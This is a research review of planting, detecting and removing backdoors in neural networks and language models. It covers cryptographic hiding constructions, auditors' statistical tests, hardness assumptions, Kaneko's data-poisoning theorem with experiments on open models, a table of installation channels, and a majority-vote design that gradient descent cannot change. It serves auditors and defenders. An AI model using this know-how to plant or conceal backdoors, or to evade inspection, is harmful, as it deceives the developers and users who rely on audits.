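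An auditor could have done better on some of these models just by measuring accuracy. Without the backdoor, the classifiers built on ResNet-18, a standard network, got 86.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, as did the honest references. The backdoored versions averaged 78.3%. The references' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so anyone who knows what such a model normally achieves could easily see the 8.5-point gap. Vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as most language models, lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points of accuracy when backdoored.

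The tested models also lie outside the range that the proof covers. The proof requires the variance of the multiples of s, divided by the variance of the noise, to be small compared with

k √(log d / t)

where k is the number of non-zero entries in s and t is the number of edited lists. For ResNet-18 with ten categories, this comes to about 17. The actual ratio was at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the ratio does not grow systematically with d, and so is compatible with a theorem about large d. But the theorem needs the ratio to become small relative to the limit, and here it is more than 500 times too large.

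An auditor who has the original weights could subtract the old file from the new one, and the edit would be obvious. In units of the noise's variance, the noise contributes about 512 to the total squared change in each list, and the multiples of s contribute another 9,200 on average. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has no original to subtract, but a developer whose own employee edited the file may well have one. That developer could already tell that the file had changed by comparing hashes.

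### What a flag is worth

As before, the advantage is the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flags backdoored models and clean ones. An auditor cannot judge from this figure alone how far to trust a flag. For example, a detector that flags 12% of backdoored models and no clean ones has an advantage of 0.12, but all its flags are correct.

Averaged over every combination, the three detectors flagged 32% of the backdoored models and 27% of the clean ones, a gap of 5 points. Ignoring the sign of each gap raises the average to 12 points, but this counts as successes the several combinations in which a detector flagged more clean models than backdoored ones.

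Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 classifiers, and 1% of them have this backdoor.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,673 | 7,227 | 9,900 |

Of the 2,705 flagged models, 32 are backdoored, so a flag raises the chance that a model is backdoored from 1% to 1.2%. If we assume the full 0.12, so that the detector flags 39% of the backdoored models, the chance rises to 1.4%.

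A flag multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate, here 0.32/0.27, or about 1.2. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the ratio must reach 99 before a flag is as likely to be right as wrong. A detector that catches 32% of backdoored models would therefore have to flag no more than about one clean model in 300.

UNICORN appeared to do much better in one test, flagging five of the ten backdoored vision transformers trained on traffic signs and none of the ten clean ones. But ten clean models are too few to establish that it never raises a false alarm. A detector that wrongly flags 26% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in ten, and at that rate a flag would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only 1.9%. The repository would have 2,673 innocent flags and nobody to call about them, whereas a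 bank clerk can clear an innocent break with a phone call.

### Is a model with added noise an honest model?

Choudhary and colleagues defend their noisy reference by arguing that if two models give the same answer on every input, either both have a backdoor or neither does, so a detector that flags the reference has flagged a harmless model. They proved that modest noise leaves the answer unchanged wherever the original classifier's top score has a clear lead. In their experiments, the reference agreed with the original on between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images, and the trigger's success rates on the two models differed by less than one percentage point.

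*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a reference is not a naturally occurring set of weights. Developers do not normally add random noise to a classifier's last layer after training it. The theorem shows that an auditor cannot feasibly distinguish this noise from noise that contains a backdoor, but it does not rule out a test that distinguishes a noisy classifier from an untouched one. Such a test would flag every model with this backdoor.

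That test would be unsound by Choudhary and colleagues' definition, because it would also flag the harmless reference. But an auditor can ask who added the noise without first proving it harmful. In a bank, an unexplained entry is a break even if it turns out to be innocent. So the reference is a fair stand-in only where honest developers have ordinary reasons to add this kind of noise. If they have no such reasons, the noise itself may point to a backdoor.

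Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof assumes ReLUs, which many newer networks have replaced with other functions. This objection is weaker, because the ResNet-18 and vision transformer models in the experiments had a single final layer, with no ReLU between the secret direction and the scores.

### A secret in the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid artificial noise by choosing networks whose weights are partly random even without a backdoor. Their theorem applies under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that turns n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n, and training must leave it unchanged. The remaining layers must roughly preserve the distance between any two of their inputs. The model's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

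Developers have sensible reasons to build a network this way. Random compression preserves most of the distances between data points and leaves fewer weights to train. Limiting how much the later layers can stretch distances makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

Each of the m outputs of the first layer is the product of the input with one row of the matrix. An honest trainer draws every entry from the normal distribution. The planter first picks a secret list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, then draws each row at random on condition that its product with z is almost zero. For example, if z is (1, −1, −1, 1), the row (0.8, 0.5, −0.4, −0.7) qualifies, because 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0. Adding z to any input leaves the first layer's output almost unchanged. The later layers receive only that output, so the model's final output hardly changes either.

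This backdoor lets the key holder change every entry of an input with almost no effect on the output, whereas in the usual adversarial example a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Imagine a model that condenses each payment record into a short list of numbers, which a second program compares with the customer's usual pattern. The key holder could alter every field of a record, and the second program would receive practically the same list. The backdoor can only give an altered input practically the same output as the original, so the planter cannot use it to force an output of their choice.

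### How strong it is, and how well hidden

A simple count explains why the planter has such a large advantage. The product of a random row with a given list of plus and minus ones is typically about √n in size. The chance that it falls within a small fraction κ of this size is roughly κ, and the chance that all m rows do so is κ^m. There are 2^n possible lists, so an ordinary random matrix probably has at least one that works as long as

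2^n κ^m ≥ 1, or κ ≥ 2^(−n/m)

The planter can get a list this good by choosing it before drawing the matrix, but anyone else has to search for one. For lists of plus and minus ones, the best known feasible method reaches a κ of only about √(m/n). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 0.1, while the planter's list has a κ of 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the backdoor's strength grows as 2^(n/m), reduced by smaller factors that depend on n, m and how far the later layers distort distances.

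The same count explains why the backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing. An auditor who could try all 2^n lists would find some that work, but would also find them in an honest matrix. The only statistical difference is that choosing z first slightly favours matrices with many working lists, just as picking a household by choosing a random person favours large households. This bias is small because, as Bogdanov and colleagues proved, the number of working lists varies little from one matrix to another.

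They measure the remaining difference by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any distinguisher can have, however much computing it uses. This distance is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. They also give a fast test that reaches this order, in which the auditor adds up the squares of all the entries in the first layer. The planted matrix has a slightly lower total on average, because each row lacks the normal variation in the direction z. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the expected total falls from 1,000,000 to 999,900, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, which gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.03. This advantage is small but not negligible by cryptographic standards, and a developer that tested many models from the same supplier could accumulate evidence.

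The theorem implies little about the network that Bogdanov and colleagues trained, which compressed pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For that network, √(m/n) is 0.57, and the sum-of-squares test alone would have an advantage of about 0.16. In separate trials with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 rows, the planted list gave a product of around 10^(−10), while the best products found by three search methods were between 0.03 and 0.13. An honest matrix of that size would almost never have a key this good, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could detect the planted keys. Whether any feasible test could do so is an open question.

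### When the difference is what someone knows

If the total variation distance is 0.1, the honest and planted procedures can be paired so that they produce the same matrix nine times out of ten. When the matrices match and training then proceeds identically, the finished files are the same too. Both contain the same weakness, but the planter knows a list that works, whereas nobody does in the honest case. No inspection of the file could establish which procedure produced it.

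The backdoor in this case is someone's knowledge of the secret list z, a fact about an ordinary matrix that is easy to arrange beforehand but infeasible to discover afterwards. The signature check of 2022, by contrast, was a foreign object inside the model, which a good enough instrument would find.

Reconciliation has the same limitation in banking. A trader who has been tipped off about a takeover may hold exactly the shares that the books and the custodian both record. Reconciliation finds no error, so investigators have to look for evidence of the tip in phone logs and in the timing of the trades.

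An investigator can look for a model's backdoor in two places. The first is the drawing of random numbers for the first layer, the only step at which the planter does anything unusual. The second is the backdoor's use, because subtracting an original input from its altered version gives z, as with the cosine key. Nobody could feasibly have found z by studying the model, so its appearance is strong evidence that somebody planted the backdoor.

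Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this legitimately, to prove who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and a checker runs the model on an input of all zeros and again on z. If the two outputs are nearly the same, the trainer must have known z from the start. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, run a signature check alongside an image classifier to prove ownership or admit authorised users. The same design also works as an attack, with the signature hidden in the pixels. Like the 2022 original, their check stays hidden only from an auditor with black-box access.

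### Directions that every classifier has

Eggen and colleagues also proposed their own backdoor, which requires no random secret. A network must represent two categories differently to tell them apart, so some direction in its internal numbers leads from one category to the other. The planter finds this direction by fitting a simple linear classifier to the network's internal numbers for a few hundred images. The planter then increases the variation of the weights along that direction in a layer near the output, and computes a change to the input that pushes images in the same direction.

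They tested this on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. In one test on the vision transformer, the trigger caused the clean model to misclassify none of the images of one type of white blood cell as another type, while the backdoored model misclassified 89%. The difference was much smaller for other pairs of classes. For example, the trigger caused a clean vision transformer to classify 91% of cars as lorries, and the backdoor raised this to 95%. The planter's gain over an ordinary adversarial example therefore ranges from 4 to 89 percentage points, depending on the pair.

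No one has proved that this backdoor is undetectable, but Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test would detect it. They show that an auditor would have to decide whether the weights came from normal training or from training followed by the edit. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that either process produces, and trained weights vary strongly in some directions even without a backdoor.

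The conjecture assumes a customer who cannot train clean models for comparison. That is reasonable for a hospital that buys a classifier, but much less reasonable for a developer who suspects an employee, since the developer has the data and the computers. The direction is also not secret, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor can estimate it the same way the planter did. Both this backdoor and the one in the random first layer exploit something that honest networks already contain, but anyone with a copy of the model can find this one.

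### Two constructions for language models

In the 2024 paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extend the 2022 black-box guarantee to auditors who read the model. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs. With this method, if two programs of the same size always behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. According to Eggen and colleagues, the planter converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, inserts the backdoor with cryptographic tools, and converts the result back into a network.

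This gives a white-box guarantee for a broad class of networks, including language models, but it has two serious drawbacks. Obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and the paper did not demonstrate the method on a real architecture. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the honest models in the comparison must themselves contain obfuscated circuits, which is a more severe form of the noisy reference problem. An auditor could not tell a backdoored obfuscated model from a clean obfuscated one, but would have good reason to question why a chatbot contained an obfuscated circuit at all.

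Andis Draguns and colleagues took a more practical route in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They used a compiler that translates programs into transformer layers to build cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. Their guarantee concerns elicitation, which means finding an input that activates the backdoor and so exposes it. According to Eggen and colleagues, no attacker with feasible computing power can do this, even one who reads all the weights.

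This construction resists elicitation, but Eggen and colleagues note that it does not achieve full white-box undetectability. An auditor might recognise the compiled part as something that training would not produce. The auditor would then know that someone had put a mechanism in the model, but could not activate it. Knowing this may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release the model, but not for one trying to establish what an employee intended.

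### What is proved for a production language model

Training a production language model adjusts every layer, including the first, which looks up a list of numbers for each word fragment. Each white-box construction fails to cover this case for a different reason.

| Construction | What counts as honest | Why it does not settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random features with correctly drawn numbers | One hidden layer, which training leaves unchanged |
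| Choudhary and colleagues | A finished classifier with added noise | Noisy reference; no known way to make a text trigger |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A network with a fixed random first layer | Language models learn their first layer |
| Eggen and colleagues | A normally trained image classifier | Conjecture only |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | A network that contains obfuscated circuits | Ordinary models contain none |
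| Draguns and colleagues | A transformer without the compiled part | Resists elicitation, not detection |

Choudhary and colleagues come closest in one respect. Their argument about hiding a direction in noise concerns only the weights of a layer, so it would apply equally to the last layer of a language model, with the same doubt about the reference. But they leave open whether any text could serve as a trigger by moving the model's internal numbers far enough along the hidden direction. A planter can adjust a pixel by a few steps, but can only swap one word fragment for another.

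Another, more general obstacle is that proving a backdoored model looks like an honest one requires a mathematical description of honest models. Random features have one, because a known random process generates them. The weights of a trained language model come from billions of small adjustments to fit human text, and Eggen and colleagues consider describing their distribution an open problem. The three other proofs of white-box undetectability in deep networks avoid this problem by adding noise, holding a random layer fixed or obfuscating everything.

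The situation is much clearer for an inspector who can only run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote their signature-based proof for classifiers, but the argument does not require the output to be a category. If someone attaches a signature check to a language model and substitutes a different reply whenever the signature is valid, an outsider would have to forge a signature to see any difference. This applies to a customer who reaches the model over the internet and to an outside evaluator whom the developer gives only the same access.

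None of these works proves whether an inspector inside the company who can read every weight can detect a backdoor in a normally trained language model. An employee who plants one by poisoning the training data has no proof that it will stay hidden and must hope that the developer's detection tools miss it.

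## What the proofs assume and where they stop

Each proof that a backdoor is computationally undetectable assumes that some other problem is infeasible to solve. The guarantee holds only if that assumption is true. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several problems of this kind.

| Assumption | Backdoors that depend on it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | The signature check, hidden from black-box auditors | Some cryptography in use has weaknesses, but other candidates remain |
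| Unstructured lattice problems are infeasible | The cosine backdoor | No known polynomial-time attack |
| Planted clique and sparse principal component analysis are infeasible | The ReLU backdoor, and the direction hidden in final-layer noise | Faster methods for large cliques, none for small ones |
| Efficient obfuscation exists | Obfuscated networks | Possible in theory, far too slow to run |

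The backdoor in a random first layer is a partial exception, because the limit on detecting it needs no assumption. Only the claim that outsiders cannot find its key depends on lattice problems being hard.

### One-way functions

The signature backdoor needs a one-way function, but any one-way function will work. This became important on 5 December 2026, when the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the American standards institute NIST adopted to resist quantum computers.

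The companies did not name the algorithms. *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026) reported the next day that outsiders were still guessing. The most specific public hint came from Matthew Prince of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most digital signatures in use.

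If the hint is right and Snoogle built its trigger rule on an elliptic-curve signature, an auditor who has opened the model and found the verification key might be able to forge a signature, activate the backdoor and show what it does. An auditor with black-box access would gain much less, because a forger starts from the verification key, which this auditor never sees. Snoogle could also have avoided the risk by building its signatures from a hash function, as in the scheme with two random numbers. The weaknesses may expose particular backdoors, but they do not affect the theorem.

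If one-way functions did not exist, the signature backdoor would fail, but so would the comparison of file hashes, which also needs them. A developer therefore has little reason to hope for a more general collapse of cryptography. Nothing in the public statements suggests a weakness in SHA-256, but if the outside party that keeps the hash signs it with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, that signature needs replacing.

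### Lattices with and without structure

The cosine backdoor depends on problems about short vectors in lattices. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), a reissue of the 2005 paper in which Oded Regev introduced the Learning With Errors problem, gives the usual conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within any polynomial factor. Regev also considered a stronger version that covers quantum computers, but the only evidence for it was that nobody had found a quantum algorithm that did better.

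On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices written by an internal version of its Claude model. One contains a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make encryption more efficient. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, saw the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states that Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems, and that some of its results strengthen these systems' theoretical foundation. The panel called this "meaningful evidence" that the systems are secure. The cosine backdoor is also unstructured, because its random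 lists are drawn independently and have no algebraic relation to one another.

How much a failed search proves depends on how hard people looked, so the panel urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

Even the attack on structured lattices is far from practical. The panel estimated that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest standard keys. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the result is asymptotic. It applies when the degree, which is the size of each structured component, is extremely large, whereas the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. The proofs behind the cosine backdoor are also asymptotic.

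*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) slightly weakens the case for unstructured lattices. It proves that, for certain parameters, an algorithm can solve unstructured Learning With Errors in time 2 to the power of some multiple of n / ln ln n. When n rises from a thousand to a million, ln ln n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6, so the exponent still grows almost in proportion to n, and the running time is far from polynomial.

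### How small a clique can hide?

The ReLU backdoor and the one in final-layer noise both depend on how small a planted clique can be before nobody can feasibly find it. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, by Dmitriy Kunisky and Songtao Mao, describes what algorithms could do in September 2026.

In a random network of a million points, where each pair is connected with probability one half, the largest clique that arises by chance has at most about 40 points. Anyone who could check every group of points would therefore notice a planted clique somewhat larger than that. The known polynomial-time methods need a clique whose size is at least some fixed fraction of 1,000, the square root of a million, and they slow down as that fraction shrinks. Kunisky and Mao made them faster. For a clique of about 107 points, the running time fell from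 n^4.5 to n^3.72, which is nearly 50,000 times faster with n at one million if the constants are similar.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for cliques that grow more slowly than √n, and researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail. Some cryptographers trust the conjecture enough to build on it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) combines it with a second assumption to construct public-key encryption.

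Even if the conjecture is true, it protects a planter less than signatures do, because an auditor can always gain a small advantage by counting connections. In the million-point network, a clique of 100 adds about 2,500 connections to a total whose standard deviation is about 350,000, which gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.003. This advantage shrinks only as a power of n, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The November paper's version of the conjecture rules out only advantages above one third.

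Exhaustive search also gets harder more slowly than it does for a signature. Checking every group of 40 points among a million is infeasible because there are about 10¹⁹² of them, but the number of steps grows with the problem size n roughly as n^(log n) rather than 2^n. A planter who wants a larger safety margin therefore has to enlarge the hidden problem much more than one who uses signatures.

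### Obfuscation in theory and in practice

In 2001 cryptographers proved that perfect obfuscation, in which a scrambled program reveals nothing beyond its outputs, is impossible. They then spent two decades on the weaker goal of indistinguishability obfuscation (Vitalik, *Obfuscation*, 2026). In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai achieved it under well-studied assumptions.

Nobody can run the result, because the mainstream obfuscation methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe and a much faster design, diamond iO, is still infeasible and rests on less tested assumptions, according to Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*. A third approach, local mixing, repeatedly replaces small groups of logic gates with equivalent ones, but its security does not reduce to any clean mathematical problem (Vitalik, 2026, *Obfuscation (Part III)*). A backdoor hidden this way would therefore have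 no proof that it is undetectable, like the backdoors published before 2022.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. A programmer can rewrite many problems as 3-SAT, including the search for a backdoor key, so a faster algorithm might seem to provide a backdoor detector.

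Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time. Leaving out smaller factors, it is

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. Suppose C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 65,536 variables, log n is 16, and both its square root and its logarithm are 4, so the exponent is still 65,536 and the formula shows no saving at all. With a million variables, the exponent is about 3% below n. The saving keeps growing with n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the running time never becomes polynomial.

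Rewriting a problem as 3-SAT also makes it bigger. Guessing a 128-bit signature takes at most 2¹²⁸ attempts. A formula that describes the signature check step by step could easily need tens of thousands of variables for the intermediate results, so solving it would take far longer than guessing. Fortnow notes that, for the same reason, the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

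None of the backdoor proofs assume the hypothesis. They assume that particular problems have no polynomial-time solution on random instances, which can be true even if 3-SAT is somewhat easier than people thought.

The refutation may still affect how large a key has to be. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation and run on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives such an attack. The paper gives no point at which the attack would overtake existing ones, because the sizes involved are astronomical.

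If a future attack halved the exponent for unstructured lattices, a planter would have to double the dimension to compensate. In the cosine construction, the dimension is the number of entries in the model's input, which the client's task largely determines. An image classifier with thousands of pixels may have more entries than the planter needs, but a loan form with a few dozen fields may already have too few.

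### Checking one input at a time

So far the auditor's task has been to decide whether a model contains a backdoor. A bank can also catch fraud by checking a payment before it leaves. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the equivalent check for models in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, where a defender sees one input and decides whether it is a trigger. They chose this task because the 2022 constructions had already shown that detecting a backdoor in a model can be infeasible.

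One formal model of backdoor defense is a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest function f, which answers yes or no, from an agreed class of functions. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the same distribution. Knowing x*, the attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the class. The two functions must give different answers on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input or f* with x*. The defender can read the function and draw more ordinary inputs, and must then decide which pair it received.

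If the attacker knew the trigger x* from the start, the defender could do no better than guess. The attacker could pick an honest function that returns yes only at x* and a backdoored one that returns yes only at a different random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that returns yes at a single random input, along with an unrelated random input.

If the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f, the defender can detect it by retraining. They run the suspect function on a sample of ordinary inputs, train a new function on the outputs, and compare the two functions on the input in question. Altered outputs are rare, so the sample probably contains none, and the new function learns only the normal behaviour. If the two functions disagree, the input is probably a trigger. Any single sample may be unrepresentative, so the defender repeats this many times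 and takes a majority vote.

How well this works depends on how varied the class is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to the VC dimension times ε. For a class of dimension 100 and a backdoor that alters one answer in a million, their method uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and wins more than 99.8% of the time, given enough votes. If the backdoor alters one answer in a thousand, samples of more than about 200 inputs are likely to include altered answers, and 200 inputs are too few to learn from, so the guarantee no longer holds.

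So the defender does better when the trigger is rarer, even though random testing misses rare triggers. But large models require very large samples. With a VC dimension of a billion, a 99% guarantee would take about 300 billion inputs per sample.

The learner in this proof may also need exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time learner can probably find an approximately correct function from random examples. For these classes, the defender can use that learner instead, which makes the whole defence feasible.

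### Why general circuits escape

If one-way functions and obfuscation exist, the defence fails for general circuits, which are arbitrary programs built from a feasible number of logical operations. The attacker obfuscates an honest function that is pseudorandom, meaning that it uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks like a coin toss.

To make the backdoored version, the attacker "punctures" the key, which removes the information needed to compute the answer at x* and leaves all the other answers intact. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for x* directly into the program and obfuscates the result. Retraining cannot expose the wrong answer, because the answers behave like coin tosses, and knowing the others doesn't help anyone predict the one at x*. Reading the program doesn't expose it either, because the obfuscation hides the exception for x* and the punctured key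 gives no clue whether the inserted answer is right.

How much this matters for an AI developer is debatable. A large enough network can imitate any circuit, so no feasible defence works for all networks. But the attacker in the proof also chose the honest function, and picked one that nobody can learn. A developer's honest model came out of training, so at least one learning procedure produced it. On the other hand, the attacker in the game must use a random trigger, whereas an employee can choose one, so the positive results do not cover that employee.

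Retraining is not always the best defence. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, about one input in a million reaches any given answer 20 tests deep, so a tree with 1,000 answers sends at most 0.1% of inputs that deep.

Suppose a backdoor changes the output on at most one in 2⁴⁰ inputs (about a trillion). Every input that follows the trigger's path in both the honest tree and the backdoored one gets a changed output. For so few inputs to follow both paths, the paths must contain at least 40 questions between them, so one has at least 20. The honest path is almost never that long, so the defender can count the questions on an input's path and flag the input if there are 20 or more, without retraining.

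Nobody has a comparable shortcut for language models. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a feasible defence exists even for shallow circuits, in which every path from input to output is short.

### Planting a rule means teaching it

The attacker in this game writes the backdoored function directly. A contractor who labels training data can only supply examples for the developer to train on. Kaneko proved that an attacker limited to supplying examples cannot give the trigger rule any cryptographic protection.

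Suppose the planter uses a secret rule to label 10,000 inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and pairs each trigger with the response they want. The developer trains on these examples and the backdoor works, so the model gives that response to nearly all new triggers and hardly any other inputs. Anyone can then test whether an input is a trigger by running the model and looking for the response. Training has therefore acted as a learning algorithm, turning 10,000 labelled examples into an accurate copy of the rule. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and expect an equally accurate copy.

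A feasible poisoning procedure can therefore install a rule only if the rule is feasible to learn, and a defender can then rebuild it from no more examples than the planter used. For example, poisoning could install the signature check of 2022 only if the check could be learned from labelled examples, in which case a defender could learn it too.

A secret key does not help an attacker either. If the key arrives with the input, such as in the standing instructions that precede a user's message, a defender who reads the inputs will see it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

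The theorem also covers preference data, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the higher-rated ones, as long as the planter influences training only through labelled examples of the rule. It does not cover a planter who controls the random numbers, edits the weights or designs the training inputs around a secret key. It also requires the examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

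### The test on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the planter multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Under both rules, about half of all lists are triggers.

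An attacker model learned to give a fixed hostile response to trigger lists. A defender model, trained from the same starting point on the same number of examples, learned to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The scores below are for new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable, one secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
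| Hard, sixteen secret weights | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Under the hard rule, the attacker models still scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on the lists they had trained on. They had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new triggers.

A list of 16 numbers is far too short to provide the hardness that cryptographers rely on. The gradual weight adjustments of normal training fail to learn the hard rule, but another algorithm might succeed. The experiment therefore supports the dilemma only for a planter who uses ordinary training, which is the relevant case when the planter is a contractor who just supplies data.

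Kaneko also tested triggers made of several strings appearing together. The attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples, whether the trigger had one string or ten. For three published attacks, the average accuracies were 0.86 for the attacker and 0.84 for the defender when the trigger was based on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was based on writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was based on statistical patterns of words. These triggers were designed to be hard for particular detectors to notice, but they were no harder for the defender to learn than for the attacker to install.

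### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

Rebuilding a trigger rule from known triggers is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. Kaneko's defender starts with a collection of inputs and knows which of them are triggers. A developer who only worries that an employee may have planted a backdoor has no such collection. If nobody has used the backdoor yet, the logs contain no triggers, so the developer cannot apply the theorem.

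A few known triggers may not be enough either. With ten triggers for the learnable rule, the defender models scored between 0.48 and 0.54, no better than guessing. With a thousand, they scored between 0.67 and 0.79.

An investigator who suspected the form of the rule would do much better. Each wrong position has a one in 1,024 chance of fitting ten triggers, so the chance that at least one of the 15 wrong positions fits them all is about 1.5%. Ten triggers would usually identify the secret position if the investigator thought to check positions one by one.

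Kaneko also generated the defender's examples with a tool that searches a model for likely triggers. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed. But the tool searched for inputs that produced the hostile response, so the defender already knew what the backdoor did. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor would not know which response to search for.

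### Installation channels

What a planter can hide therefore depends on the channel they use to reach the model. The table extends Kaneko's classification of these channels to the constructions for deep networks.

| Channel | Who controls it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples, including preference ratings | Data staff and contractors | Only rules that training can learn. A defender with as many labelled triggers can rebuild them. |
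| Training inputs designed around a secret key | Data staff | The theorem does not apply, but no known attack gains cryptographic protection this way. |
| Training randomness | Engineers who run the training | Backdoors hidden even from an auditor who reads the weights, with proofs for random features and fixed random first layers. |
| Direct edits to the weights | Anyone who can overwrite the file | A signature check hidden from black-box auditors, a secret direction hidden in added noise, or circuits that resist elicitation. With practical obfuscation, also triggers that no feasible test can flag as they arrive. |
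| A key supplied with the input | Whoever writes the model's standing instructions or sends it inputs | No cryptographic protection from a defender who reads the inputs. |
| An outside service that the model consults | Whoever connects the model to it | A trigger rule that appears nowhere in the weights. The defender has to control the model's network connections instead. |

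## Whether further training removes a planted behaviour

A model usually goes through more training after someone plants a backdoor in it. If a contractor slips bad examples into the main training run, several more rounds of training will probably follow before release, and a company that adapts someone else's open model trains it again on its own data. If further training reliably removed planted behaviour, developers could routinely retrain every model and worry much less about finding backdoors. Persistence means that a planted behaviour survives later training, and the evidence on it is much less clear-cut than the proofs about detection.

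### A network that training cannot change

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a planter can, in theory, completely prevent retraining from removing a backdoor. They showed how to rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it.

Gradient descent starts by computing the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry shows how much the loss (the measure of error) would change if that weight alone moved slightly. A weight whose entry is zero doesn't change. So whoever plants the behaviour needs a network in which moving any single weight leaves the output unchanged.

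To build a network that gradient descent cannot change, the planter makes three copies of the original network, gives them all the same input and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If all three copies answer 1, changing one weight can affect only the copy that contains it, so at worst the votes become 1, 0 and 1, and the majority is still 1. The final unit adds up the votes and compares the total with 1.5. Since the three unchanged copies always give a total of 0 or 3, the threshold can also move anywhere between those numbers without changing the output. Every entry in the gradient is therefore zero, whatever data and loss the developer chooses. The new network is about three times the size of the original and has one extra layer.

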